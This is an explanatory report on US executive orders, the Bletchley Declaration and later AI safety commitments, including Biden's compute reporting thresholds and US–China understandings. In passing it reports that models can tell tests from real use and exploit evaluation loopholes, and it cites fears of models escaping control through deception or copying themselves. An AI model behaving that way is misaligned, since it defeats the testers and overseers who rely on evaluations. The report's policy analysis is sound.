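# US executive policy on AI and international AI safety commitments since the Bletchley Declaration

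## Executive orders, declarations and treaties

Since 2023 governments have tried to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through presidential orders, summit declarations, company promises and understandings between the United States and China. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that assigned tasks across much of the federal government. Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of the most capable AI models. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In September 2026 his administration agreed with China to set up a line to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

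Executive orders, declarations and treaties have little in common legally, though news reports tend to call them all "agreements" or "commitments". A president can revoke an executive order alone. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate before the United States can ratify it, and a declaration such as Bletchley creates no legal duties.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term or grants a general power to issue such orders, but almost everyone accepts that presidents have that power. Disputes concern the legal basis of particular orders. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers, chiefly over the armed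 forces and foreign relations, or on a power that Congress has delegated by statute. Most orders on domestic matters depend on delegated power.

The Defense Production Act, for example, delegates power to the president to give priority to contracts that serve national defence and to allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020, during the pandemic, Trump found that meat and poultry met the act's criteria and directed the Secretary of Agriculture to keep the processing plants running. He made no new law, because Congress had already granted the power. Biden's AI order relied on the same act to require developers to report on their largest models.

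Courts can strike down an executive order that no statute authorises, as the Supreme Court did in 1952. President Harry Truman had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. Congress had earlier considered and rejected seizure as a way of settling labour disputes. Courts still use the scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has stayed silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. A president who wanted to require AI developers to obtain a licence would have to find a statute that allows it, or ask Congress for one.

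Most orders are more modest and apply only within the government. The White House's *Executive Order 14150* (2025) directs the Secretary of State, in two sentences, to bring the department into line with an "America First" foreign policy. The rest is largely standard limits: officials must follow existing law, they can spend only what Congress has appropriated, and nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court, so an outsider cannot sue an agency merely for ignoring it. Biden's AI order was far longer but worked in the same way, by assigning tasks and deadlines. For instance, it gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely.

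An executive order stays in force when the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can change or revoke it. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to post a notice telling workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. Congress can prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia. It can also cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, or refuse to fund it. It seldom does, since a president who likes the order can veto the bill; Richards cites a study suggesting that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. AI policy that rests on an order alone therefore lasts only as long as successive presidents keep it.

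### From declaration to treaty

The president has more instruments to choose from in foreign affairs, but the word "treaty" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In international law, a treaty is any agreement between states that binds them once it is in force. American lawyers usually keep the word for agreements that two-thirds of the Senate has approved. An "executive agreement", which the president concludes without that vote, is therefore a treaty only in the first sense. Most of what follows relies on the American rules set out in *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a companion report from the same research service.

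A declaration is the least binding instrument. Governments that endorse one create political expectations but take on no legal duty. The executive branch claims the authority to endorse declarations without asking Congress, and a later president can withdraw in the same way. If a government ignores what it endorsed, the others can protest or stop keeping their own commitments, but they have no legal claim. Non-binding texts can still be influential. Mulligan gives the example of the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made commitments on borders, human rights and military confidence-building. The Bletchley Declaration is also a non-binding political commitment.

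A law that took effect in September 2023 requires the executive branch to publish, and report to Congress, non-binding instruments likely to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. The law exempts instruments based on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding on military AI could well be exempt.

Calling a document a memorandum of understanding does not always settle whether it is legally binding. In British usage, the term means an informal record of an arrangement without legal force, and Inner Temple Library's *faqs researching treaties* notes that the UK neither publishes such memoranda nor registers them with the United Nations. The US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs, however, warns that the name does not automatically make a document non-binding for the United States, and suggests an express disclaimer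 where the parties want no legal force. Without one, two governments could sign the same memorandum and disagree about whether it binds them. Departments and agencies commonly make memoranda within their own field of work. Either side can abandon a non-binding memorandum with only political consequences, as with a declaration. If the memorandum is binding, the rules for executive agreements apply.

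Executive agreements are binding, and by the estimates Mulligan cites, they account for more than 90% of the international agreements the United States makes. Some rest on legislation passed by both houses of Congress, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did, and some on an earlier treaty. Others rest only on the president's constitutional powers, like the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. How an agreement can be ended depends largely on how it was made. A president can terminate an agreement made on presidential authority alone without Congress, but if Congress took part, its statute may set conditions. The law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization requires a year's notice of withdrawal, which is why Biden could cancel the first Trump administration's 2020 notice before it took effect.

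Of these instruments, a treaty in the American sense needs the most domestic agreement. The executive branch negotiates and signs it, two-thirds of the Senate must approve it, often with conditions, and the president then ratifies it. Arms control agreements have traditionally been treaties, and the Senate has declared that it will consider agreements to limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only in that form. One exception was the first US–Soviet agreement limiting strategic offensive arms, which both houses approved as ordinary legislation in 1972. Senators would probably still demand that a binding cap on military AI be a treaty. The Constitution does not specify how to end a treaty, and members of Congress have gone to court over presidents' claims that they can do it alone. The British government's guidance on *UK Treaties* describes a different process,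 in which ministers lay the text before Parliament, ratify it under a 2010 act and register it with the UN.

Breach of a binding agreement has legal consequences, whether or not the Senate voted on it. The injured state may take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would otherwise be unlawful, to push the other side back into compliance. The United States did this when France breached a 1946 agreement on air services, and an arbitral tribunal upheld the American measures, according to the American Society of International Law's *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*. No international police force enforces such rulings. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an existing treaty, American courts will follow the law, but the United States will still be in breach internationally.

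Many treaty provisions bind the United States internationally, but its courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not take the place of such a law. An executive order would face the same limit, so a treaty on AI would often need legislation from Congress to have much effect inside the country.

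A company pledge falls outside this range because a firm makes it. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord described its steps as voluntary and left open whether to turn them into law later.

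### Frontier AI and the risks governments saw in 2023

The Bletchley Declaration uses the term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks without separate training for each. A frontier model from 2023 would look ordinary in 2026, so rules meant to last need a more stable marker. Regulators have often used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

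Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gives three examples of what officials feared: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or escape human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The definition applies even if the developer has added safeguards against such uses, presumably because safeguards can fail.

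The first two dangers are forms of misuse, in which someone with bad intentions uses a capable tool. The third, loss of control, can happen without anyone intending harm. In 2023 all three were largely forecasts. By November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing Chinese models as "dangerous" and already in use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

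### Why states coordinate, and how far

All of these dangers cross borders. Attackers can reach a hospital's computers from another continent, an engineered pathogen travels with its hosts, and anyone can copy a model's files once they leak. Strict domestic rules therefore only partly protect a country from models trained or run elsewhere.

An example with invented numbers shows why this gives states a reason to act together. Suppose a testing rule imposes a loss of 3 units on a country's developers and reduces the expected damage from AI by 2 units in each of two countries, because accidents and attacks spread. A country that adopts the rule alone loses 3 and gains 2, so it is worse off. If both adopt it, each loses 3 and gains 4. But each would do better still if only the other adopted it, because it would gain 2 and lose nothing. Both countries therefore prefer joint adoption to having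 no rule, but neither has a reason to go first or, without some check on the other, to keep its word.

States also have a simpler reason to talk, which is to avoid retaliating by mistake. A government whose power grid fails may be unable to tell a deliberate attack from another country's AI system out of control, and it may respond to the wrong one. Before the November 2026 summit, Bessent said the new US–China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Warning each other about such incidents helps both sides even if they trust each other very little.

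How much states must give up depends on the level of coordination. The least demanding level is information sharing, in which governments exchange test methods, research findings or warnings. One example is the incident channel that the White House announced on 25 September 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A warning may expose a security failure or reveal what a country's models can do, but a government can decide case by case what to share.

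Aligning rules goes further. Each state keeps its own laws but makes them compatible with the others', for example by adopting the same definition of a serious incident or requiring the same test before release. Developers then gain less by moving to the laxest country. The difficulty is mostly domestic, because legislatures and regulators have to adopt rules they would not otherwise have chosen.

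Accepting limits is the hardest level of commitment. A state promises not to do something it could do and might benefit from, such as training models above a certain size or letting a weapon choose its targets on its own. States gain the most from cheating at this level, so these promises depend heavily on verification, the means by which one party checks another's compliance.

The level of coordination between states does not determine the legal form of their agreement. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states agreed a binding treaty that mainly requires them to share information, by notifying others of a nuclear accident. In November 2026, the US and China reached an understanding on military AI. Bessent said in a television interview that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is a limit on what states do, but a statement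 of this kind does not by itself create a treaty.

### Timeline, July 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven US AI companies make voluntary safety pledges at the White House. |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI. |
| 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union agree the Bletchley Declaration. |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the UK host the second AI summit, in Seoul. |
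| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris; the US and the UK do not sign its declaration. |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. |
| 25 September 2026 | The White House announces a US–China channel for AI incidents. |
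| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and leaders of AI companies sign a voluntary accord. |
| 19 November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. |

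## What the Bletchley Declaration commits governments to

The Bletchley Declaration commits governments to continuing to cooperate, studying the risks of frontier AI together and building their own policies, but not to testing models, passing laws or restraining developers. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments and ten companies went somewhat further in a statement on testing models before release. The countries present also backed an international scientific report, now in its second edition.

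### Why Britain called the summit

The British government announced the summit in June 2023 but took months to name a date and place. RUSI's *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse* (2023) gave this delay as one reason for low public confidence in the summit. A week before it began, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, and that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said governments lacked a shared understanding of the risks. He wanted them to agree the first international statement on AI risks and to set up an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). He did not want new laws yet, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible ones for a technology so poorly understood. He was therefore unlikely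 to ask the other governments for binding rules.

Sunak also invited China, and some in his own party objected. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation because "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2023). She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control, and recalled that Britain had ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks over similar concerns. Sunak replied that any serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. When China endorsed the Declaration, he told the summit that those who would have excluded China and those who thought agreement impossible had both been wrong (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). China's endorsement does not quite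 answer Truss's objection, however, because the Declaration commits its signatories to very little that China could violate.

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that the organisers had planned for about 100 people, partly because the venue was small. About 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Ministers, company executives, academics and civil society groups spent 1 November in roundtables on the risks of frontier AI and who should deal with them. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reported that US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and China's Vice Minister of Science and Technology, Wu Zhaohui, both called for cooperation from the same stage. The governments agreed the Declaration that day.

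### What the governments agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) applies the term "frontier AI" to highly capable general-purpose models and potentially harmful narrow systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Britain's pre-summit definition, quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), covered only general-purpose models. The declaration's broader definition could include, for instance, a specialised biology model that cannot hold a conversation. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, and the word "today's" in the declaration is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the definition now covers many ordinary models. If it means the current date, a model stops qualifying once better ones appear, even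 though it is no less dangerous.

The best-known sentence in the Declaration refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The Declaration links frontier risks to misuse and to "unintended issues of control", and expresses most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not define "catastrophic" or estimate how likely such harm is, so a government that thought the chance tiny could still endorse the sentence. Its wording is less stark than the warning about human extinction that Sunak had quoted in a speech the week before. Still, the United States and China both endorsed this description of the danger, so neither can easily claim later that it never accepted that catastrophic harm was possible.

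The signatories affirm that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems and should meet it through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". No developer is a party to the Declaration, and the official list contains only countries and the European Union. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and others "also signed on to the non-binding agreement", but the companies actually joined the testing statement of the following day. Unless a law or a company's own promise backs it, the responsibility is only the governments' view of what developers should do.

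The governments then set themselves an agenda with two items. The first is to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them, keeping it up to date as capabilities grow. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", which means that each government writes its own. This second item includes more openness from developers, methods for evaluating models, tools for safety testing, and public-sector expertise. These are the nearest thing in the text to concrete measures, but the governments agreed only that their agenda "will focus on" them.

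Most of the main verbs in the Bletchley Declaration express opinions, which do not require governments to act. The signatories "affirm" that AI should be safe and "recognise" that this is a unique moment to act. They also "encourage" all relevant actors to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities, a request addressed mostly to companies. Only "resolve", which occurs four times, comes close to a promise. The governments resolve to work together for safe AI, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks and extend it to more countries, to support an international network of safety research, and to sustain a global dialogue while continuing that research. None of this restricts what a government or a company may do. The words "commit" and "shall" do not occur in the Declaration, although the British government wrote in the Chair's Summary that it "committed" countries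 to collaborate on the science.

The Declaration's qualifiers weaken its commitments further. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times, and each government judges what is appropriate. On frontier risks, the governments resolve to cooperate "to identify, understand and as appropriate act". They have therefore agreed to understand the risks, but each government decides whether to act on them. The phrase "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" occurs twice, once on classifying risks and once on national policies. Under that wording, the EU can adopt a detailed AI law, Britain can adopt none and China can keep its own system. The signatories also recognise that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which a government could cite to defend repealing its AI rules.

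The Declaration sets no deadlines. The only future date it mentions is in the statement that the governments "look forward to meeting again" in 2024. It sets no thresholds for computing power or capability, although two days earlier Biden's executive order had set a compute threshold for reporting. It creates no secretariat and relies on "existing international fora". Governments need not report to one another on what they have done, and there are no consequences if they do nothing. The Declaration does not mention military AI.

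Some participants at Bletchley wanted more than the Declaration contains. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, calling for an investigation of every significant AI incident and a system of alerts. Participants also discussed making developers prove that a model is safe before they deploy it, having governments test models early in training, and eventually putting voluntary commitments into law. The Chair's Summary lists these ideas as topics for later summits.

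The Declaration is easy to join because it commits governments to so little. It contains no procedure for accession, but New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU. In the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety* (2024), the technology minister, Judith Collins, called the Declaration "an important international agreement" that affirms AI's potential for society and the economy.

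### The testing statement of 2 November

On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" governments. *Safety Testing: Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (UK government, 2023), which came out of the meeting, names 11 governments: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also names 10 companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All except Mistral, which is French, were American or American-owned.

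These participants recognised the importance of collaborating to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, before and after release. The governments also accepted a growing role in seeing that frontier models developed in their countries are evaluated by people outside the companies that develop them. That goes beyond the Declaration. It also meant that the plan depended most on the US government, since most of those companies were in the United States.

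The testing statement's wording is still cautious. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in public testing capability. They "will plan to collaborate" and to share results with countries where a developer will deploy the model, if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". British officials described the outcome more boldly in the Chair's Summary, which says that governments and companies agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release, and that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The testing statement contains neither promise in those terms. The more solid part of the plan was the separate decisions by Britain and the United States to set up testing institutes.

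China did not back the testing statement, which was more specific than the declaration but had the support of far fewer governments. Wu had attended the leaders' meeting that day, but he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and the public learned of his presence only when his ministry announced it on 3 November. The ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the proposal, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge* (2023). Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said on television that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of like-minded countries. It is unclear whether China rejected the text or Britain never seriously sought China's agreement.

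### The International AI Safety Report

The clearest result from Bletchley's agenda was scientific. On 2 November the countries present agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Under the terms in the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), the writers would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. A panel of experts from the participating countries would advise them, and Britain would supply the secretariat.

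An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. Because the field changes quickly, two shorter updates followed before the next edition, the second in November 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the summit in New Delhi. It seems to be the latest, since *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, still cites it as current.

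Several of its findings bear on what governments agreed at Bletchley. Evidence of real cyberattacks using AI has grown. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Testing before release has also become harder. Models can more often tell a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. This is a problem for the plan of 2 November, which assumed that a competent government tester would find the capabilities that mattered. Although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most risk management remained voluntary.

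Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the 2026 advisory panel, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's summary of the report (2026). The countries include every original signatory of the Declaration except the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. But a nomination commits a government to little. The IPCC's member governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes the summaries hard for them to disown. The AI report's panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers keep full discretion over the content. This protects the writers' independence, but it also means a government can nominate an expert and accept none of the findings.

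### Could a government break the Declaration?

A government cannot be in legal breach of the Bletchley Declaration, because the Declaration creates no legal duties. Could another government still fairly complain that its partner had gone back on a specific sentence in it?

The Declaration leaves signatories room to test no models at all. For the 18 of the 28 original countries not named in the testing statement of 2 November, the only relevant text is the Declaration's agenda, which mentions testing tools and public-sector capability among the things that national policies include. A country with no frontier developers could say that its circumstances do not call for any testing. Even the 11 governments in the testing statement only planned to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances". Germany was one of them, and in February 2026 its member of the scientific report's panel, Antonio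 Krüger, was still calling for a German AI safety institute, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). Germany may test models without an institute, but the lack of one suggests that the statement compelled little.

Closing an existing institute looks worse because it reverses something a government has already done, but the Declaration does not mention institutes. In the testing statement, participants "welcomed" their creation but did not promise to keep them open. A government could close its institute, move a few testers to another ministry and claim that it still had the public capability the agenda describes. Other governments would have better grounds for complaint if Britain did this, because Britain wrote into the testing statement that its institute would help other countries develop their own capability. If any other signatory did it, they could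 only express disappointment.

The third case is a developer that releases a powerful model untested. It would be ignoring the "particularly strong responsibility" that governments assigned to it, but it never signed the Declaration, and no signatory promised to stop such a release. If it was one of the ten companies of 2 November, critics could point out that it shared the view, in the testing statement, that rigorous assessment before release is "critical". They could also cite the Chair's Summary, but the companies' agreement there covers only the "next iteration" of their models, which is now several generations old. A developer outside the ten, such as any Chinese company, agreed to neither document. Any real obligation would have to come from a company's own pledge or from national law.

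A government could still plainly contradict the Declaration, for example by denying that frontier AI poses serious risks or by refusing all further dialogue about them. The American absence from the 2026 panel is perhaps the closest actual case, since it is hard to reconcile with a resolution to build a shared scientific understanding. But the United States could point out that the report countries agreed to support in 2023 was due before the next summit, and that the interim version appeared in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit.

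### Criticisms and replies

The people who agreed to these texts knew they were vague. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the UK government's press release of 2 November that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". The organisers replied that a single summit could not settle the matter, and that it was too early to legislate for a technology that governments did not understand. That answer was fair in 2023, when few governments had staff who could test a model, but it is less convincing after more than two years in which, according to the scientific report, most risk management stayed voluntary.

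Other critics thought the wrong people had been invited. Shortly before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, noted complaints about a "narrow cast list". Unions and experts quoted in Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023) said Sunak's light-touch regulation was failing to protect workers. In a statement to the UK Parliament the week after the summit, the government said it had gathered the views of hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) also lists groups that often criticize the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

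This addresses the complaint about the guest list better than the worry about company influence. Sunak presented government testing as the solution to companies evaluating their own models. Yet the testers depended on what he called "privileged access", which the companies had granted voluntarily and could presumably withdraw, so the testers had reason to stay on good terms with them.

The summit also drew criticism for what the Institute for Government described as a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks", at the expense of harms that AI was already causing. The organisers replied in the Chair's Summary that work on frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing ones. The Declaration calls bias, privacy and fairness "critically important", but its two-item agenda covers only frontier risk. The scientific report has since moved further in the same direction. Its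 first edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but Bengio and colleagues left these out of the second to concentrate on frontier risks, partly because other bodies, such as a new UN scientific panel, would cover the broader concerns.

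## Biden's 2023 executive order and the Bletchley summit

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed two days before the Bletchley Declaration, pursued several of the same aims through instructions with deadlines. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and test results, and it assigned American officials tasks abroad. By the time Trump revoked the order, federal agencies had reported finishing more than a hundred of its tasks.

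### What developers had to report

The order's main demand on AI developers is in section 4.2. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the full text in the Federal Register, gave Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which the order cites as a whole without naming a particular power in it. The stated aim was "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. The act exists to keep the country supplied, so the order had to treat unsafe AI as a kind of supply problem. A developer could have argued in court that Congress never meant the act to cover safety reports on commercial software.

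The order based the duty to report planned training on the amount of computation involved, because nobody can be sure how dangerous a model is before training it. The Commerce Department was to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of a computing cluster had to report it if its machines were in one data centre, had fast enough connections, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

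At its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, a cluster at the reporting threshold would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the 10^26-operation threshold for general-purpose models. Real training runs achieve only part of the maximum, and at 40% the same run would take 29 days. The government would therefore know of any single data centre that could produce a reportable general-purpose model in about a month. Cluster reports were less useful for detecting biological models, because a cluster with a hundredth of the reportable capacity could in theory reach their 10^23-operation threshold in 28 hours. The government would then have to rely on the developer's own report.

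Developers had to describe the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they kept those secure. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, was to write guidance for such tests. Until it did, developers were to report any tests they had run on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence events through other software, or copy itself.

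The order's reporting requirement did not make companies prove that their models were safe or have them tested independently. It set no pass mark and created no licence, so a company that reported alarming results could still release the model. Biden described the order as much stronger in the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), saying it would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used" and share independent test results. The reports were still compulsory, whereas the version of Trump's 2026 order on frontier models that Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) analysed disclaimed any mandatory authority.

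The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) from January said that agencies had finished every task due within 90 days of the executive order, including the disclosure requirements. Its *Fact Sheet* (2024) for the order's first anniversary in October said that developers had told the Commerce Department about their test results, training plans and large clusters. Commerce had also proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly.

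These are the administration's accounts of its own work, and it used the word "completed" loosely. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced in July 2024 that agencies had met every 270-day deadline, but it also shows that the new guidelines on preventing misuse of dual-use models were only a draft for public comment.

### Foreign customers of American cloud providers

A developer abroad can train a model on computing power rented from an American company, without owning any advanced chips. Section 4.2 of the order tried to make this training visible to the government too. It relied on a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015.

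Commerce had 90 days to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be useful in cyberattacks. Each report would at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. Providers would also have to stop supplying foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information. Another proposal, due within 180 days, would require foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their payment details and IP addresses.

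Until Commerce set its own conditions, the cloud rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of reportable size, with no lower threshold for biological models. An American company that trained a biological model with 10^24 operations would have to report it, but a cloud provider would not have to report a foreign customer who did the same. This gap probably exists because the legal basis for the cloud rules was an emergency concerning cyberattacks, not pathogens.

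The order told Commerce to propose rules imposing these duties on cloud providers, but the White House's list of first-year accomplishments does not mention the proposed rules. They made no exception for allies, so a British laboratory renting an American cluster would have triggered a report just as a Chinese one would. The rules would have let Washington learn about foreign AI development without other governments' agreement.

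### The international tasks in section 11

Section 11 of the order covered work with other governments. It gave most of the tasks to the State and Commerce Departments, and one set of tasks to Homeland Security.

| Task | Lead | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand talks with allies and lead work on an international framework for AI | State | None | Continuing diplomacy |
| Plan for global engagement on AI standards | Commerce | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Published July 2024 |
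| Report to the president on carrying out the standards plan | Commerce | 180 days after the plan | Fell due just after the order's revocation |
| Playbook on AI in global development | State and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) | 365 days (29 October 2024) | Published September 2024 |
| Global AI research agenda | State and USAID | 365 days (29 October 2024) | Published September 2024 |
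| Plan to promote safety guidelines for critical infrastructure abroad | Homeland Security | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Reported complete; follow-up report due early 2025 |

The State Department's first and most ambitious task was to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made since July 2023, and to develop common principles of regulation and accountability. Progress on this task was the hardest to check because the order set no deadline and required no document, so officials could count almost any meeting as progress. The White House later credited this work with results including a UN resolution on AI that China co-sponsored.

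Commerce's task produced a more definite result, NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), which sorts possible standards by how ready the science is. It lists terminology, testing methods, ways of tracing digital content and plans for responding to incidents as urgent and mostly ready. Techniques for explaining how a model reaches its outputs still needed "significant foundational work". NIST warned that a standard written ahead of the science could be useless or even harmful, so the Declaration's "appropriate evaluation metrics" may take time to develop. It also described the federal government as one participant among many in a system that private companies lead, so the plan could not promise that any particular standard would emerge.

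NIST approved the plan on 25 July 2024, so the progress report was due around 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked the order. NIST staff still reissued the plan that April, with minor editorial changes (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*).

The playbook and the research agenda came out about a month early, according to AIhub's *US Global AI Research Agenda report released* (2024). Both are mainly about using AI for the UN's development goals and have little to do with the frontier risks discussed at Bletchley.

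### Harris in London

Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States at the summit, but she gave her main speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, while the first day's roundtables were under way at Bletchley. In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity and called for global action on them. She then argued that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". She gave the examples of an elderly man losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and a young father going to prison because of biased facial recognition, and asked whether such harms were not existential for the people affected.

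Harris meant her speech to correct the debate around the summit. According to a White House briefing relayed by Bilbassy-Charters (2023) in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, many people wanted governments to focus overwhelmingly on catastrophic threats, and Harris would press for action on present harms as well. She was making much the same complaint as the summit's critics, though as a guest of the host government. The speech probably came too late to affect the Declaration, which governments agreed to that day and whose agenda was confined to frontier risk.

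Harris also announced the US AI Safety Institute. According to the White House fact sheet for her trip, the institute would sit inside NIST, write guidelines and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and evaluate models, including by red-teaming. It would share information and research with similar bodies abroad, including Britain's planned institute. It would also advise regulators on labelling AI-generated content and on harmful discrimination by algorithms, in keeping with Harris's wider definition of safety.

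The executive order gave NIST much of the work that the institute took on, but it did not create the institute. A national security memorandum in October 2024 served as the institute's formal charter and made it the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. Because Congress had not created the institute, a later administration could rename it or change its work without asking Congress.

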